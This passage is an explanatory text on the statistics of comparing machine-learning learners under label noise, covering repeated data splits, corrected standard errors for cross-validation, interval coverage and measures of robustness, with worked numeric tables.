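Retraining on the same split hardly lowers this floor, because the difficult test rows stay difficult. If the learner has no random steps, retraining produces the same model and doesn't lower the floor at all. When two models are tested on the same rows, the floor for the difference in their accuracy depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 10% of rows, the standard error of a small difference is √(0.1/*n*), or 3.2 percentage points with 100 rows and 0.3 with 10,000.

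### What repeated splitting adds

Each split of a table of 1,000 loans tests only 200 of them, but many splits eventually test them all. One would expect repeated splitting to help about as much as having five times as many test rows. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured this benefit in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* as the *sample gain*, the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score.

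After 200 splits of simulated data, each with a fifth of the rows held out for testing, the gain was about 5 for a simple linear method and about 15 for a method that draws random features at every fit. On real tissue images and restaurant reviews, the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. Gains can exceed 5 because an unstable learner makes different mistakes each time it is trained, and averaging partly cancels them.

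A few splits are enough to forecast the gain. The *redundancy* ω is the correlation between two models' errors on rows that both of them tested, multiplied by the test fraction. After K splits, the gain is roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

For a large set of randomised decision trees, ω was 0.18, which predicts a gain of 4.5 after 20 splits and 5.3 after 100. The measured gain after 20 splits was 4.3. For a small neural network, ω was 0.065, which predicts a gain of 8.9 after 20 splits, compared with a measured gain of 6.8. The formula tends to overestimate the gain for very small tables, but it shows when further splits would add too little to be worth the time.

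In the same study, Eve and colleagues tested the choice in the worked example. With 100 training rows, they compared 20 fits on one split with one fit on each of 20 splits. A new split for each fit reduced the standard deviation of the averaged test error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 for every learner. This agrees with Bouthillier and colleagues, and also shows that extra splits still help after every row has been in the test part. However, the measure covers only the error from limited test data, and Eve and colleagues leave systematically wrong labels to future work.

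More splits also helped to rank learners. With 240 training images, the network MobileNetV2 was 0.9 points more accurate than DenseNet121 on a very large reference set. They ranked in that order in 46% of trials with a single split and in 82% with 20 splits. On the reviews, one network beat the other on most splits but sometimes failed to learn, so its mean was lower. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend judging learners by how often one beats the other, which would favour the network that sometimes fails. Anyone who can't accept a failed model should look at the mean and the worst runs.

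*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Buturović, 2026) compares three ways of scoring candidate settings, using every combination of five samples of training images and five seeds. With 100 chest radiographs, the chosen setting's validation AUC was 11.6 points closer to its test AUC when averaged over five held-out parts than when measured on a single fixed validation set. With 3,000 radiographs the difference was 1.2 points, and on a 200-class set of photographs the error was negligible with all three methods. The results also support repeated splitting as a way to get better estimates from small data, but averaging took five times the computation and the final models were generally about equally good.

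Fresh validation splits help when every candidate gets the same ones. In the paper's results, drawing a new split for each candidate gave larger errors than keeping one fixed split in 11 of 12 medical comparisons. Candidates tested on different splits are not paired, and the winner is probably often one that was tested on an easy split.

### What three or five runs can support

Three runs can establish a large effect. *QLPO* (2026) introduces a training method of that name, meant to make language models reason more briefly, and compares it with GRPO over three seeds. Average response length was 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens with GRPO and 6,753 ± 830 with QLPO, a difference of about three standard errors, and the difference was even clearer in a second pair of models. Accuracy was 68.7 ± 0.5 with GRPO and 69.0 ± 0.4 with QLPO, a difference smaller than its standard error.

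To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs about 8(*s*/δ)² independent runs, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, plus about two when that number is small. If *s* is 2 points, detecting a 2-point lead takes 10 runs and detecting a 1-point lead takes 34. Detecting the 0.3-point difference in *QLPO* would take nearly 40 seeds per method if the runs were unpaired. Bouthillier and colleagues use a different criterion, under which 29 runs are enough to recognise a learner that wins 75% of the time. By the same formula, recognising one that wins 60% of the time takes about 180.

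Agreement among a few pairs is weak evidence by itself. If two learners are equally good, one or the other will win all three pairs 25% of the time, all five 6% of the time and all eight 0.8% of the time. Koyun's reported p-value of 0.0078 is this 0.8%, the smallest value the test can give with eight pairs.

The spread is even harder to estimate than the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation may be from half to six times the value computed from three runs, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value computed from five. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) sensibly treats a gain of 2.9 points as noise because it is less than twice the standard deviation between seeds, 1.59 points. But that standard deviation was computed from two seeds, so it could easily be far too low or too high.

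Rare failures are also easy to miss with only a few runs. If a learner collapses in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no collapse is 73% with three runs, 59% with five and 12% with twenty.

### Choosing a design

For small tables, where a fit takes seconds, every run should use a new split, mask and initialisation, shared by all the learners. Twenty to thirty runs per noise rate are a reasonable start. Stratified splits are especially useful at high noise rates, where a learner may predict nearly the same class for everything, so that its score depends on the class mix of the test set. In Eve and colleagues' experiments, stratifying halved the variance of a single split's accuracy for a network that had barely learned, but made no clear difference for three others.

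On image benchmarks with an official test set, each run can still use a new mask, a new split into training and validation images, and new initial weights. Five to ten paired runs will usually reveal a difference of a percentage point or more. Differences of a few tenths of a point are close to the smallest that 10,000 test images can resolve, and running more seeds won't settle whether they would hold on other images. If there is enough compute, a few runs on new random splits of the combined training and test images are more informative than ten more seeds.

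When language-model runs are expensive, researchers should repeat the unchanged baseline first. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls this the control condition, because it shows how much scores vary when the recipe stays the same. In that paper, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance implied by the usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

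Each repeat should also draw new training data and a new mask. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) crossed three independent data draws with eight training seeds for a computer-using agent. The training seed explained at most 10% of the variance, while the data draw explained 48% on the hardest task, though this estimate is rough because there were only three draws. Subsampling one batch instead of drawing independent data halved the standard deviation, from 0.36 to 0.18, and hid serious failures. Three of ten runs on independent data scored below 0.10, but none of the 24 runs on subsamples did.

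If the budget allows only three runs per method, the runs should be paired across methods, and the paper should report all three scores for each. Three runs can support a claim about a difference several times larger than the baseline's spread. A single run at each noise rate can reveal a gross failure, but it can't show which of two methods is better when their scores are a point apart.

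## What a mean and standard deviation over splits can show

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84.0 ± 2.0 for learner A at 20% noise, over 25 random splits of the loans. If 2.0 is the standard deviation, a typical run was about two points from the mean, but if it is the ordinary standard error (the standard deviation divided by √25), a typical run was about ten points away. A table therefore has to state which one it reports. Neither shows whether A is better than learner B, because that depends on the standard error of the difference between their accuracies.

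### Spread, error of the mean and error of a difference

The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary, so adding splits gives a more precise estimate of it but doesn't make it smaller. It is useful to somebody who will train only once and wants to know how badly that could turn out, but it overstates that risk because part of the spread comes from which rows are tested. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points, with 200 of the 1,000 loans tested in each run. Even if every model got exactly the same 84% of loans right, the random choice of test loans would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Since variances add, this leaves about √(3² − 2.3²) = 1.9 points for differences between the models.

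The standard error of the mean depends on what would change if the study were repeated. Dividing the standard deviation over R splits by √R estimates how far their mean lies from the average over all possible splits of the same 1,000 loans. But a claim about a learner also covers other loans, and another sample of 1,000 would give a different mean, however many splits the experimenter ran on each. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, make this distinction and also warn that a stable result can still answer the wrong question. For example, if the splits aren't grouped by borrower, the scores may agree closely but all be too high.

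For two learners run on the same splits, the differences between A's and B's scores have the variance

*s*<sub>A</sub>² + *s*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* *s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>,

where *r* is the correlation between the two learners' scores. Two separate plus-or-minus figures contain no information about *r*. The loss from noise is also a difference, between the clean score and the noisy score on the same split, so it needs its own standard deviation too.

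### Overlapping bands

Here are illustrative accuracies for two learners on the same five splits. The lower part of the table has the same five scores for learner B in another order:

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner A | 84 | 80 | 87 | 82 | 77 | 82.0 | 3.8 |
| Learner B | 81 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 74 | 79.0 | 3.1 |
| A minus B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
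| Learner B, reordered | 74 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 79 | 79.0 | 3.1 |
| A minus B, reordered | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

A paper would print 82.0 ± 3.8 and 79.0 ± 3.1 in both cases, and the bands overlap between 78.2 and 82.1. With the original order, A wins on every split by a fairly steady margin, but with the other order its average lead could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from the printed bands, so a paper that compares learners on the same splits should report the differences between their scores on each split.

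Overlap between bands is a poor guide even for unpaired runs, because its meaning depends on what the bands show. If two means have equal standard errors, bands of one standard error that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16, so a gap alone is weak evidence of a difference. Two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so the intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear. Bands of one standard deviation are an even worse guide, because they don't narrow as runs are added.

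### Why repeated splits are dependent

The usual standard error, *s*/√R, assumes that the R results are independent, but results from random splits of one table are not. If each split tests 200 of 1,000 loans, two splits share 40 test loans on average, and their training sets overlap much more. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how this overlap affects the standard error.

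Let each result (a score, or a difference between two scores) have variance *v*, and let any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is then

*v*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/R).

More splits shrink the second term, but the mean always keeps a variance of *v*ρ from the data that all the splits share. The variance the experimenter computes from the results, *s*², leaves this shared part out, because it measures only how the results differ from one another. On average it equals

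*v*(1 − ρ).

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the number by which to multiply *s*²:

1/R + ρ/(1 − ρ).

With independent results, ρ is zero and this is the familiar 1/R. Otherwise the experimenter needs a value for ρ, and the results themselves can't supply one. Nadeau and Bengio make a deliberately crude approximation. They suppose that the learner's error on a given row doesn't depend on which other rows it trained on. Two results are then correlated only through the test rows they have in common. If each split has *n*<sub>2</sub> test rows and *n*<sub>1</sub> others, the correlation is *n*<sub>2</sub>/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>), or 0.2 for the loans, and ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes *n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>. The corrected standard error is

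*s* √(1/R + *n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>).

The experimenter divides the mean difference by this standard error and compares the result with a t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. Validation rows count towards *n*<sub>1</sub> because choosing settings is part of the learning procedure. With 600 training, 200 validation and 200 test loans, the ratio of test rows to *n*<sub>1</sub> is 200/800 = 1/4.

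In the example with five splits, the corrected standard error is 1.4 × √(1/5 + 1/4) = 0.95 points for the original order. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points for that order and from −6.1 to 12.1 points for the other.

### A worked example with 50 splits

Suppose two learners differ in accuracy by 0.025 on average over 50 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. Each split tests on a tenth of the rows and trains on the rest, so the ratio of test to training rows is 1/9. The ordinary standard error is 0.040/√50 = 0.0057, which gives t = 4.42 and a p-value of about 0.00005. The corrected standard error is 0.040 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 0.0145, which gives t = 1.73 and a p-value of about 0.09. The correction widens the 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.036 to an interval from −0.004 to 0.054.

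The table shows what happens if the mean and standard deviation stay the same while the number of splits changes:

| Splits | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary t | 1.98 | 4.42 | 6.25 | 19.8 |
| Corrected t | 1.36 | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| t needed at the 5% level | 2.26 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| False alarms with the ordinary test | 15% | 44% | 57% | 85% |

The corrected t can never exceed 1.88, however many times this table is split, so establishing the difference requires more rows. The last line gives the chance that an ordinary test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally good learners, if the approximation for ρ is right and the results follow a bell curve. An experimenter who runs 1,000 splits and uses the ordinary formula is almost certain to find a difference even when the learners are equally good.

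Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by simulation. They drew 500 samples of 300 rows from a collection of 20,000 printed letters and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour rule, using tests meant to give false alarms 10% of the time. The ordinary test on repeated splits gave false alarms far more often than that, while the corrected test came close to 10%. This is encouraging because the approximation should be poor for learners that change a lot with the training rows, and Nadeau and Bengio give trees and nearest-neighbour rules as examples of such learners. Using more than 15 splits did little to help the test detect real differences.

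If every run of a contamination experiment has a new noise mask, part of the spread comes from the masks. The masks are independent between runs, so averaging reduces that part, but the correction doesn't take this into account. For example, if the standard deviation over 50 runs is 4 points, half of the variance comes from the masks, and the ratio is 1/4, the correction gives a standard error of 4 × √(1/50 + 1/4) = 2.1 points. Applying the correction only to the variance from the splits, and dividing the variance from the masks by 50, gives 1.5 points. The correction is therefore cautious here, and an experimenter who has estimated the two variance components separately can get a more accurate standard error. If all the splits share one mask, the standard error is too small, because the spread doesn't include how much the result would change with another mask.

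### The two roles of each row

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, replace the approximation with an exact formula. It is based on the fact that each row affects the average score both as test data and as training data. The splitting method determines how much weight the row has in each role. For a fixed training size, the variance of the average score has two parts. *Sampling variance* comes from having this data set rather than another and is the same for every splitting method. *Split noise* comes from randomly assigning rows to training and test sets, and repeating the splits reduces it.

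With ten independent random splits that each test a fifth of the loans, each loan is tested twice on average, but about 11% of the loans are never tested and about 12% are tested four times or more. Five-fold cross-validation divides the rows into five equal parts, or folds, and tests on each fold a model trained on the other four. Two rounds of it also take ten fits, but they test every loan exactly twice. If the effects of retraining are small, the uneven testing makes the variance of the average about 40% higher with the random splits than with the two rounds of cross-validation. With 50 random splits the excess is 8%. In the example with a ratio of 1/9, the excess for 50 splits is 18%, which makes the standard error about 9% larger and accounts for the gap between a *t* of 1.73 and the limit of 1.88.

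The theory also shows that one common plus-or-minus figure means little. Some experimenters run ten-fold cross-validation several times and report the standard deviation of the resulting averages. Each average already uses every row equally, so their spread reflects only the remaining noise from the random splits. For well-behaved learners, this noise becomes negligible compared with the sampling variance as the data set grows. A tiny standard deviation therefore shows only that reshuffling the same rows hardly changes the result, not how much the result would change with another data set.

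O'Connell and Speiser also show that, for large samples, the Nadeau–Bengio correction is exact if the learner trains by minimising the same smooth loss that the experiment reports. A network trained on cross-entropy and scored on accuracy doesn't meet that condition, and the correction can then be too large or too small. They find that, to a first approximation, the number of folds doesn't affect the variance, contrary to the common belief that more folds increase it because the training sets overlap more. AUC is a partial exception, because ordinary cross-validation compares only positive and negative cases in the same fold. One round of ten-fold cross-validation therefore uses a tenth of the possible pairs, and fewer folds can be better.

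In simulations with three measures of performance and up to 1,000 rows, the actual variances were between 0.99 and 1.06 times the predicted ones. The simulations used one simple learner whose formulas O'Connell and Speiser could work out, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how large each part of the variance is for a neural network. The theory also fixes the training seeds or averages over them, so variation from seeds adds to the variance it predicts.

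### A correction with the number of splits left out

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, give an example of the correction going wrong. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers and tried to predict each one's final accuracy from its first five epochs. One of their questions was whether measurements of gradients and weights improve the predictions beyond what the loss and accuracy curves provide. They compared the two sets of measurements on the same ten random splits, with a quarter of the runs in each test part, which is the right design. They then multiplied the ordinary standard error by

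√(1 + *n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>)

and called this the Nadeau–Bengio correction. The actual correction, written as a multiple of the ordinary standard error, is

√(1 + R*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>).

With ten splits and a ratio of 1/3, their factor is 1.15 and the correct one is 2.08, so their intervals should be 1.8 times as wide. Because their factor omits R, the number of splits, it stays at 1.15 however many splits are run. Their intervals therefore still shrink towards zero as splits are added, which the correction is meant to prevent. With 1,000 splits, the correct factor would be 18.3.

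Naik and colleagues report that all 18 of their intervals exclude zero. Six of these are for R² (the share of the variation in final accuracy that the predictions explain). Widening them changes two results, both for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images:

| Gain in R² | Mean | Published interval | Corrected interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small convolutional network | 0.0115 | 0.0043 to 0.0187 | −0.0015 to 0.0245 |
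| Multilayer perceptron | 0.0046 | 0.0019 to 0.0073 | −0.0003 to 0.0095 |

The other four gains remain, including the largest, 0.060, so the main finding holds, but the claim that the improvement appears in every setting does not. Naik and colleagues had already described the smallest gains as too small to matter in most practical settings. They omit the intervals for the other 12 comparisons, so readers can't redo them.

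A reader can catch this mistake in a few seconds by comparing the reported "corrected" standard error with *s*√(*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>), where *s* is the standard deviation over splits. The corrected standard error is always larger than this value, so if the reported one is smaller, something is missing from the calculation.

### Why k-fold cross-validation can't measure its own variance

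The test parts in a single round of *k*-fold cross-validation don't overlap, so the argument about shared test rows doesn't apply, but the results are still dependent because of how the models are trained. With five folds, any two models share three-quarters of their training rows, and the rows that test one model help to train the others. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula can estimate the variance of the cross-validation result without bias for every learner and every kind of data.

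Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, set out the three quantities involved. Call the variance of the error on one row *a*<sub>1</sub>, the covariance of the errors on two rows in the same fold *a*<sub>2</sub>, and the covariance for two rows in different folds *a*<sub>3</sub>. With *n* rows in K folds, the variance of the average error is

(1/*n*)*a*<sub>1</sub> + ((*n*/K − 1)/*n*)*a*<sub>2</sub> + ((*n* − *n*/K)/*n*)*a*<sub>3</sub>.

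For 1,000 loans and five folds, the three weights are 0.001, 0.199 and 0.8. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Estimating variances and covariances means using squares and products of the observed errors. If μ is the learner's true average error, the square of one error has the expected value *a*<sub>1</sub> + μ². The product of two errors from the same fold has the expected value *a*<sub>2</sub> + μ², and the product of two from different folds *a*<sub>3</sub> + μ².
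2. An unbiased estimate must combine these three with the weights in the formula, or it will get the *a* terms wrong.
3. Those weights add up to 1, so the combination has an expected value equal to the variance plus μ².
4. Removing μ² requires weights that add up to 0, and no set of weights can add up to both 0 and 1.

Other functions of the errors don't help, because without further assumptions nobody knows their expected values.

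An example shows informally why this must be so. Suppose an unlucky sample makes the learner's error two points higher on every row. The errors will look exactly like those of a learner that is two points worse. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from a single data set, but the standard error should account for the size of such shared shifts. Nadeau and Bengio had proved a similar result for repeated random splits in 1999, which is why their correction has to assume a value for ρ.

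The proof shows that no formula works in every case, but it doesn't rule out deliberately wide intervals, formulas that rely on assumptions about the learner, or procedures that need more than one round of cross-validation.

### Which error cross-validation estimates

An interval also has to estimate a specific quantity. A bank that has trained a model on its 1,000 loans will want to know that model's error, while a researcher comparing learners will want the average error of the models each learner would produce from different samples of that size. Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation estimates this average better than it estimates the error of the one trained model.

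For linear regression by least squares with normally distributed errors, they prove that the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's actual error across data sets with the same inputs. Cross-validation on a second data set, with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes, would therefore be just as good a guide to the first model's error. The proof covers only this case, but earlier authors had noticed a weak relationship between the two errors more generally.

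This suits a contamination experiment, because its conclusions are about learners. It is less suitable for a bank about to use one particular model, which is another reason to set aside some verified loans for testing that model.

Bates and colleagues also give a simple case in which the ordinary interval fails. They simulated 90 rows with 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy, *nested cross-validation*, runs cross-validation within many subsets of the data and compares each result with the error on the rows left out of that subset. This brought the miss rate close to the intended level in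 many of their examples, but it requires fitting the model many more times.

### Stable learners and unstable comparisons

The simple interval is valid for some learners. Pierre Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 that for large samples, one can treat the *n* held-out errors as independent if the learner is *stable*, which roughly means that replacing one training row hardly changes its error on other rows. For a stable learner with 84% accuracy on 1,000 loans, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

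This interval covers only the average performance of the *k* models from that one round of cross-validation. It leaves out how much the models would change if they were trained on another sample. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, retraining accounted for 45% of the variance for the Brier score (the average squared error of predicted probabilities). An interval that omits this variance is about a quarter too narrow if it is used to describe the learning algorithm's performance.

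Comparing two learners is harder than assessing one. In 2025, Alexandre Bayle, Lucas Janson and Lester Mackey showed that two learners can each be stable while the difference between them is not. Stability requires the effect of replacing one training row to be small relative to the spread of the quantity the interval describes. For one learner, this is the spread of its errors from row to row, which stays about the same as the data set grows. For two similar learners, it is the spread of the difference between their errors, which can shrink towards zero as their predictions converge, so that the small changes from retraining are no longer negligible. Their example compares two versions of a simple relative of the lasso, a linear regression method that drops weak inputs. In their simulations, the intervals also failed for the lasso itself.

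Studies of label noise often compare similar learners, such as the same network with two loss functions or the same method with two settings. Pairing the runs is still right, but the confidence interval for a small difference between two learners may be unreliable even if each learner is proven stable.

### How often real intervals are right

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how often a 95% interval built from five-fold cross-validation scores contains the AUC on held-out rows. Roth split each real tabular data set in half, ran cross-validation on one half and held out the other. The test covered logistic regression, random forests and decision trees, each on 1,774 to 1,850 data sets. Intervals extending 1.96 ordinary standard errors either side of the mean score contained the held-out AUC only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the value that the t distribution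 gives for five scores, raised this to 70%.

A second comparison used three rounds of cross-validation on 1,761 data sets:

| Share of intervals that were correct (%) | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary standard error, × 1.96 | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary standard error, t value | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Nadeau–Bengio correction | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Bootstrap of the whole procedure | 66.9 | 22.4 |
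| Standard deviation of the folds, × 1.96 | 87.4 | 86.5 |

The correction therefore raised coverage from about 59% to about 76%. The 55% comes from the first experiment, so it isn't the right baseline for this gain. Roth recommends the interval in the last row, which does not divide by √5.

These figures exaggerate the problem, because the AUC on the rows set aside is itself an estimate. It comes from as many rows as the cross-validation used, so it has about the same sampling error. The difference between two independent, equally precise estimates is typically √2 times as large as the error in either one. A perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would therefore contain the other estimate only about 83% of the time. The recommended interval contained it 87% of the time, which suggests that the interval is somewhat too wide. Ordinary intervals still do badly, containing it only 55% of the time.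 Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 would give about 76% even if the five fold scores were independent, so dependence between folds and other faults account for the remaining shortfall of about 20 points.

The Nadeau–Bengio correction may also have performed modestly because its interval was calculated with 1.96 instead of the t value of 2.78 that Nadeau and Bengio intended. With five folds, the correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + 5/4) = 1.5. With 2.78, the interval would extend 4.2 ordinary standard errors either side, almost as far as the recommended interval, which extends 4.4. With 1.96, it would extend only 2.9, barely more than the plain t interval. The coverage of 76% looks much more like that of the narrower version. Roth also lists a version of the correction with a t value, but the two versions have identical coverage, to the decimal, for both learners,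 so they were probably calculated the same way.

Roth's test covers one learner's AUC at a time, without added noise. It is not yet known how often intervals for a paired difference contain the true difference at 20% or 40% label noise. Heavy noise could make them less reliable by making learners less stable.

Small data sets give wide intervals, however carefully the experimenter computes them. Gaël Varoquaux found in 2018 that cross-validated accuracies in brain-imaging studies have error bars of about ±10 points with 100 samples, and that the standard error across folds strongly understates them. Most of that width comes from the small number of test rows, since 100 rows give about ±8.5 points at 75% accuracy.

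### What to print beside a comparison

For two learners compared on repeated splits, a table should give the mean difference, the standard deviation of the differences, the number of splits, and the sizes of the test set and the remaining data. A reader can use these to compute the corrected interval or try another value of ρ. Publishing the individual scores is even better, because a few failed runs can produce the same mean and standard deviation as a small, steady loss.

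An experimenter can also compute the smallest difference that a data set could establish. With many splits, this is about 2*s*√(*n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>). If a pilot of ten splits of the loans gives differences with a standard deviation of 3 points, and *n*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> is 1/4, the smallest difference is 3 points. Showing a lead of one point would then require about nine times as many loans, or tests over many data sets.

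## From scores to a claim of robustness

Suppose learner A's accuracy on the loans falls from 92% with clean labels to 80% at 20% label noise, while learner B's falls from 85% to 79%. A is more accurate in both cases, so it is the more robust learner if "robust" means "accurate despite noise". If the word means "little affected by noise", B is more robust, because it loses only 6 points while A loses 12. No learner is more robust in this second sense than one that always predicts "repaid", because its accuracy doesn't fall at all.

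### Five measures and how each misleads

Here are the full (illustrative) degradation curves:

| Accuracy (%) at a noise rate of | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner A | 92 | 88 | 80 | 69 | 57 |
| Learner B | 85 | 83 | 79 | 74 | 66 |
| Always "repaid" | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Write *c* for the accuracy with clean labels and *x* for the accuracy with noisy ones, both in percent. The *absolute drop* is *c* − *x*. The *relative loss of accuracy* (RLA) divides the drop by the clean accuracy. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, proposed the *equalized loss of accuracy* (ELA), which measures the loss from a perfect score instead:

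RLA = (*c* − *x*)/*c*

ELA = (100 − *x*)/*c* = RLA + (100 − *c*)/*c*.

Lower is better for all three. Two other measures use the whole curve. The first is the average accuracy over the range of noise rates, computed as the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. The second is the failure point, the noise rate at which accuracy first falls below a threshold, here 75%.

| | Drop at 20% | RLA at 20% | ELA at 20% | Average, 0–40% | Failure point |
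| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner A | 12 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 77.9 | 25% |
| Learner B | 6 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 77.9 | 28% |
| Always "repaid" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 60.0 | 0% |

The absolute drop favours learners that have little to lose. A starts 32 points above the majority-class baseline and B only 25.

RLA has the same fault, because dividing by clean accuracy treats zero as the floor when the real floor for these loans is 60%. Sáez and colleagues point out that a random classifier gets a perfect RLA of 0. They also give real examples from 32 data sets in which they changed exactly 10% of the training labels. On a set of sonar signals, the accuracy of the decision tree C4.5 rose from 72.5% to 73.4%, while that of a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, fell from 86.6% to 85.9%. RLA ranks the tree first, although the SVM is over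 12 points more accurate on the noisy data. Researchers still use the measure. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors on degraded images, relies mainly on one minus the relative loss. It describes this measure as independent of absolute performance, but also reports a linear relationship between the two.

ELA correctly ranks the constant rule last. But when two learners have the same noisy accuracy, it ranks the one with the higher clean accuracy first, even though that learner lost more. A learner that falls from 95% to 79% has an ELA of 0.22, and one that stays at 80% has 0.25, so the first ranks higher despite losing 16 points and being less accurate under noise. In Sáez and colleagues' results, RLA and ELA rank different learners first on 13 of the 32 data sets. On all 32, however, the learner ranked first by ELA also has the higher accuracy at 10% noise, so comparing those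 accuracies directly would have given the same winners.

The area depends on the range of noise rates. A and B have the same average from 0 to 40%, but A is 4.5 points ahead from 0 to 20% and 4.5 points behind from 20 to 40%. The average over the full range doesn't show that a user with 10% noise should choose differently from one with 35% noise.

The failure point depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, B fails at a higher noise level than A, but with 80%, A fails at 20% noise and B at about 17%. The measure also assumes that accuracy keeps falling as noise increases. *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise* states this assumption explicitly in order to describe every learner with an S-shaped curve, but real curves can violate it. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026), a network trained with the mean absolute error on tissue images scored 78.5% with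 clean labels, fell to 48.8% at 10% noise and partly recovered at higher rates. A failed training run is a likelier cause than the noise itself, because it is hard to see why 10% noise should do more harm than 40%. Repeating the training with new seeds would test this explanation.

It is better to report clean and noisy accuracy side by side, because each of these numbers leaves out something a user needs. *VanillaBench* (2026) does this for networks trained to resist deliberately altered images, and keeps the two figures separate because the trade-off has two dimensions.

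### The difference between two drops

To test whether learner B is more robust than learner A, in the sense that noise lowers its score less, the experimenter needs four scores for each split and noise mask. The experimenter trains both learners on the clean and the noisy version of the same training rows, computes how far each learner's score drops, and subtracts one drop from the other. *TabPFN* (2025), which tests a transformer for tabular data, trains every classifier this way, on a clean and a corrupted copy of each training set.

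Five splits might give the following:

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, clean | 93 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 92 | 1.6 |
| A, 20% noise | 83 | 76 | 81 | 82 | 78 | 80 | 2.9 |
| B, clean | 86 | 83 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 85 | 1.9 |
| B, 20% noise | 79 | 80 | 82 | 76 | 78 | 79 | 2.2 |
| A's drop | 10 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 2.1 |
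| B's drop | 7 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 2.6 |
| A's drop minus B's | 3 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4.6 |

The last row has a larger standard deviation than any of the four scores. Subtraction removes whatever the scores have in common, such as an easy set of test loans, but each score also has some luck of its own, and the difference contains all four portions. On the second split, for example, the wrong labels happened to hurt A a lot and B very little. If all four scores have standard deviation *s* and every pair has correlation *r*, the difference of drops has standard deviation

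2*s*√(1 − *r*),

which is larger than *s* unless *r* is above 0.75. Pairing is still worthwhile, since without any correlation the figure would be 2*s*.

With the correction for overlapping splits, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from −2.6 to 14.6, so five splits aren't enough to establish that B loses less. If 25 splits gave the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.8 to 11.2, which would establish it for this table of loans. If there are several masks per split, the experimenter should average the noisy scores within each split before computing the interval, because they all share one clean score.

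The difference between the two drops also equals A's lead on clean data minus its lead on noisy data, here 7 − 1 = 6. "B is more robust" therefore means only that A's lead shrinks. Whether A is still ahead at 20% noise is a separate question, and the interval for its lead there would run from −3.4 to 5.4 over 25 splits.

When two learners are nearly the same, the difference between their drops is probably no safer to rely on than an ordinary difference in error, and more data may not make its confidence interval reliable. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) proved that for two lasso fits with slightly different penalties, the instability of the comparison, relative to its natural spread, grows with the number of rows.

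### Tests over many data sets

A general claim about learners needs more than one data set. The standard reference on statistical tests for such claims is Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). The sample size in these tests is the number of data sets, so a study with 14 data sets and 50 splits of each has a sample size of 14. The splits only make each data set's average more reliable.

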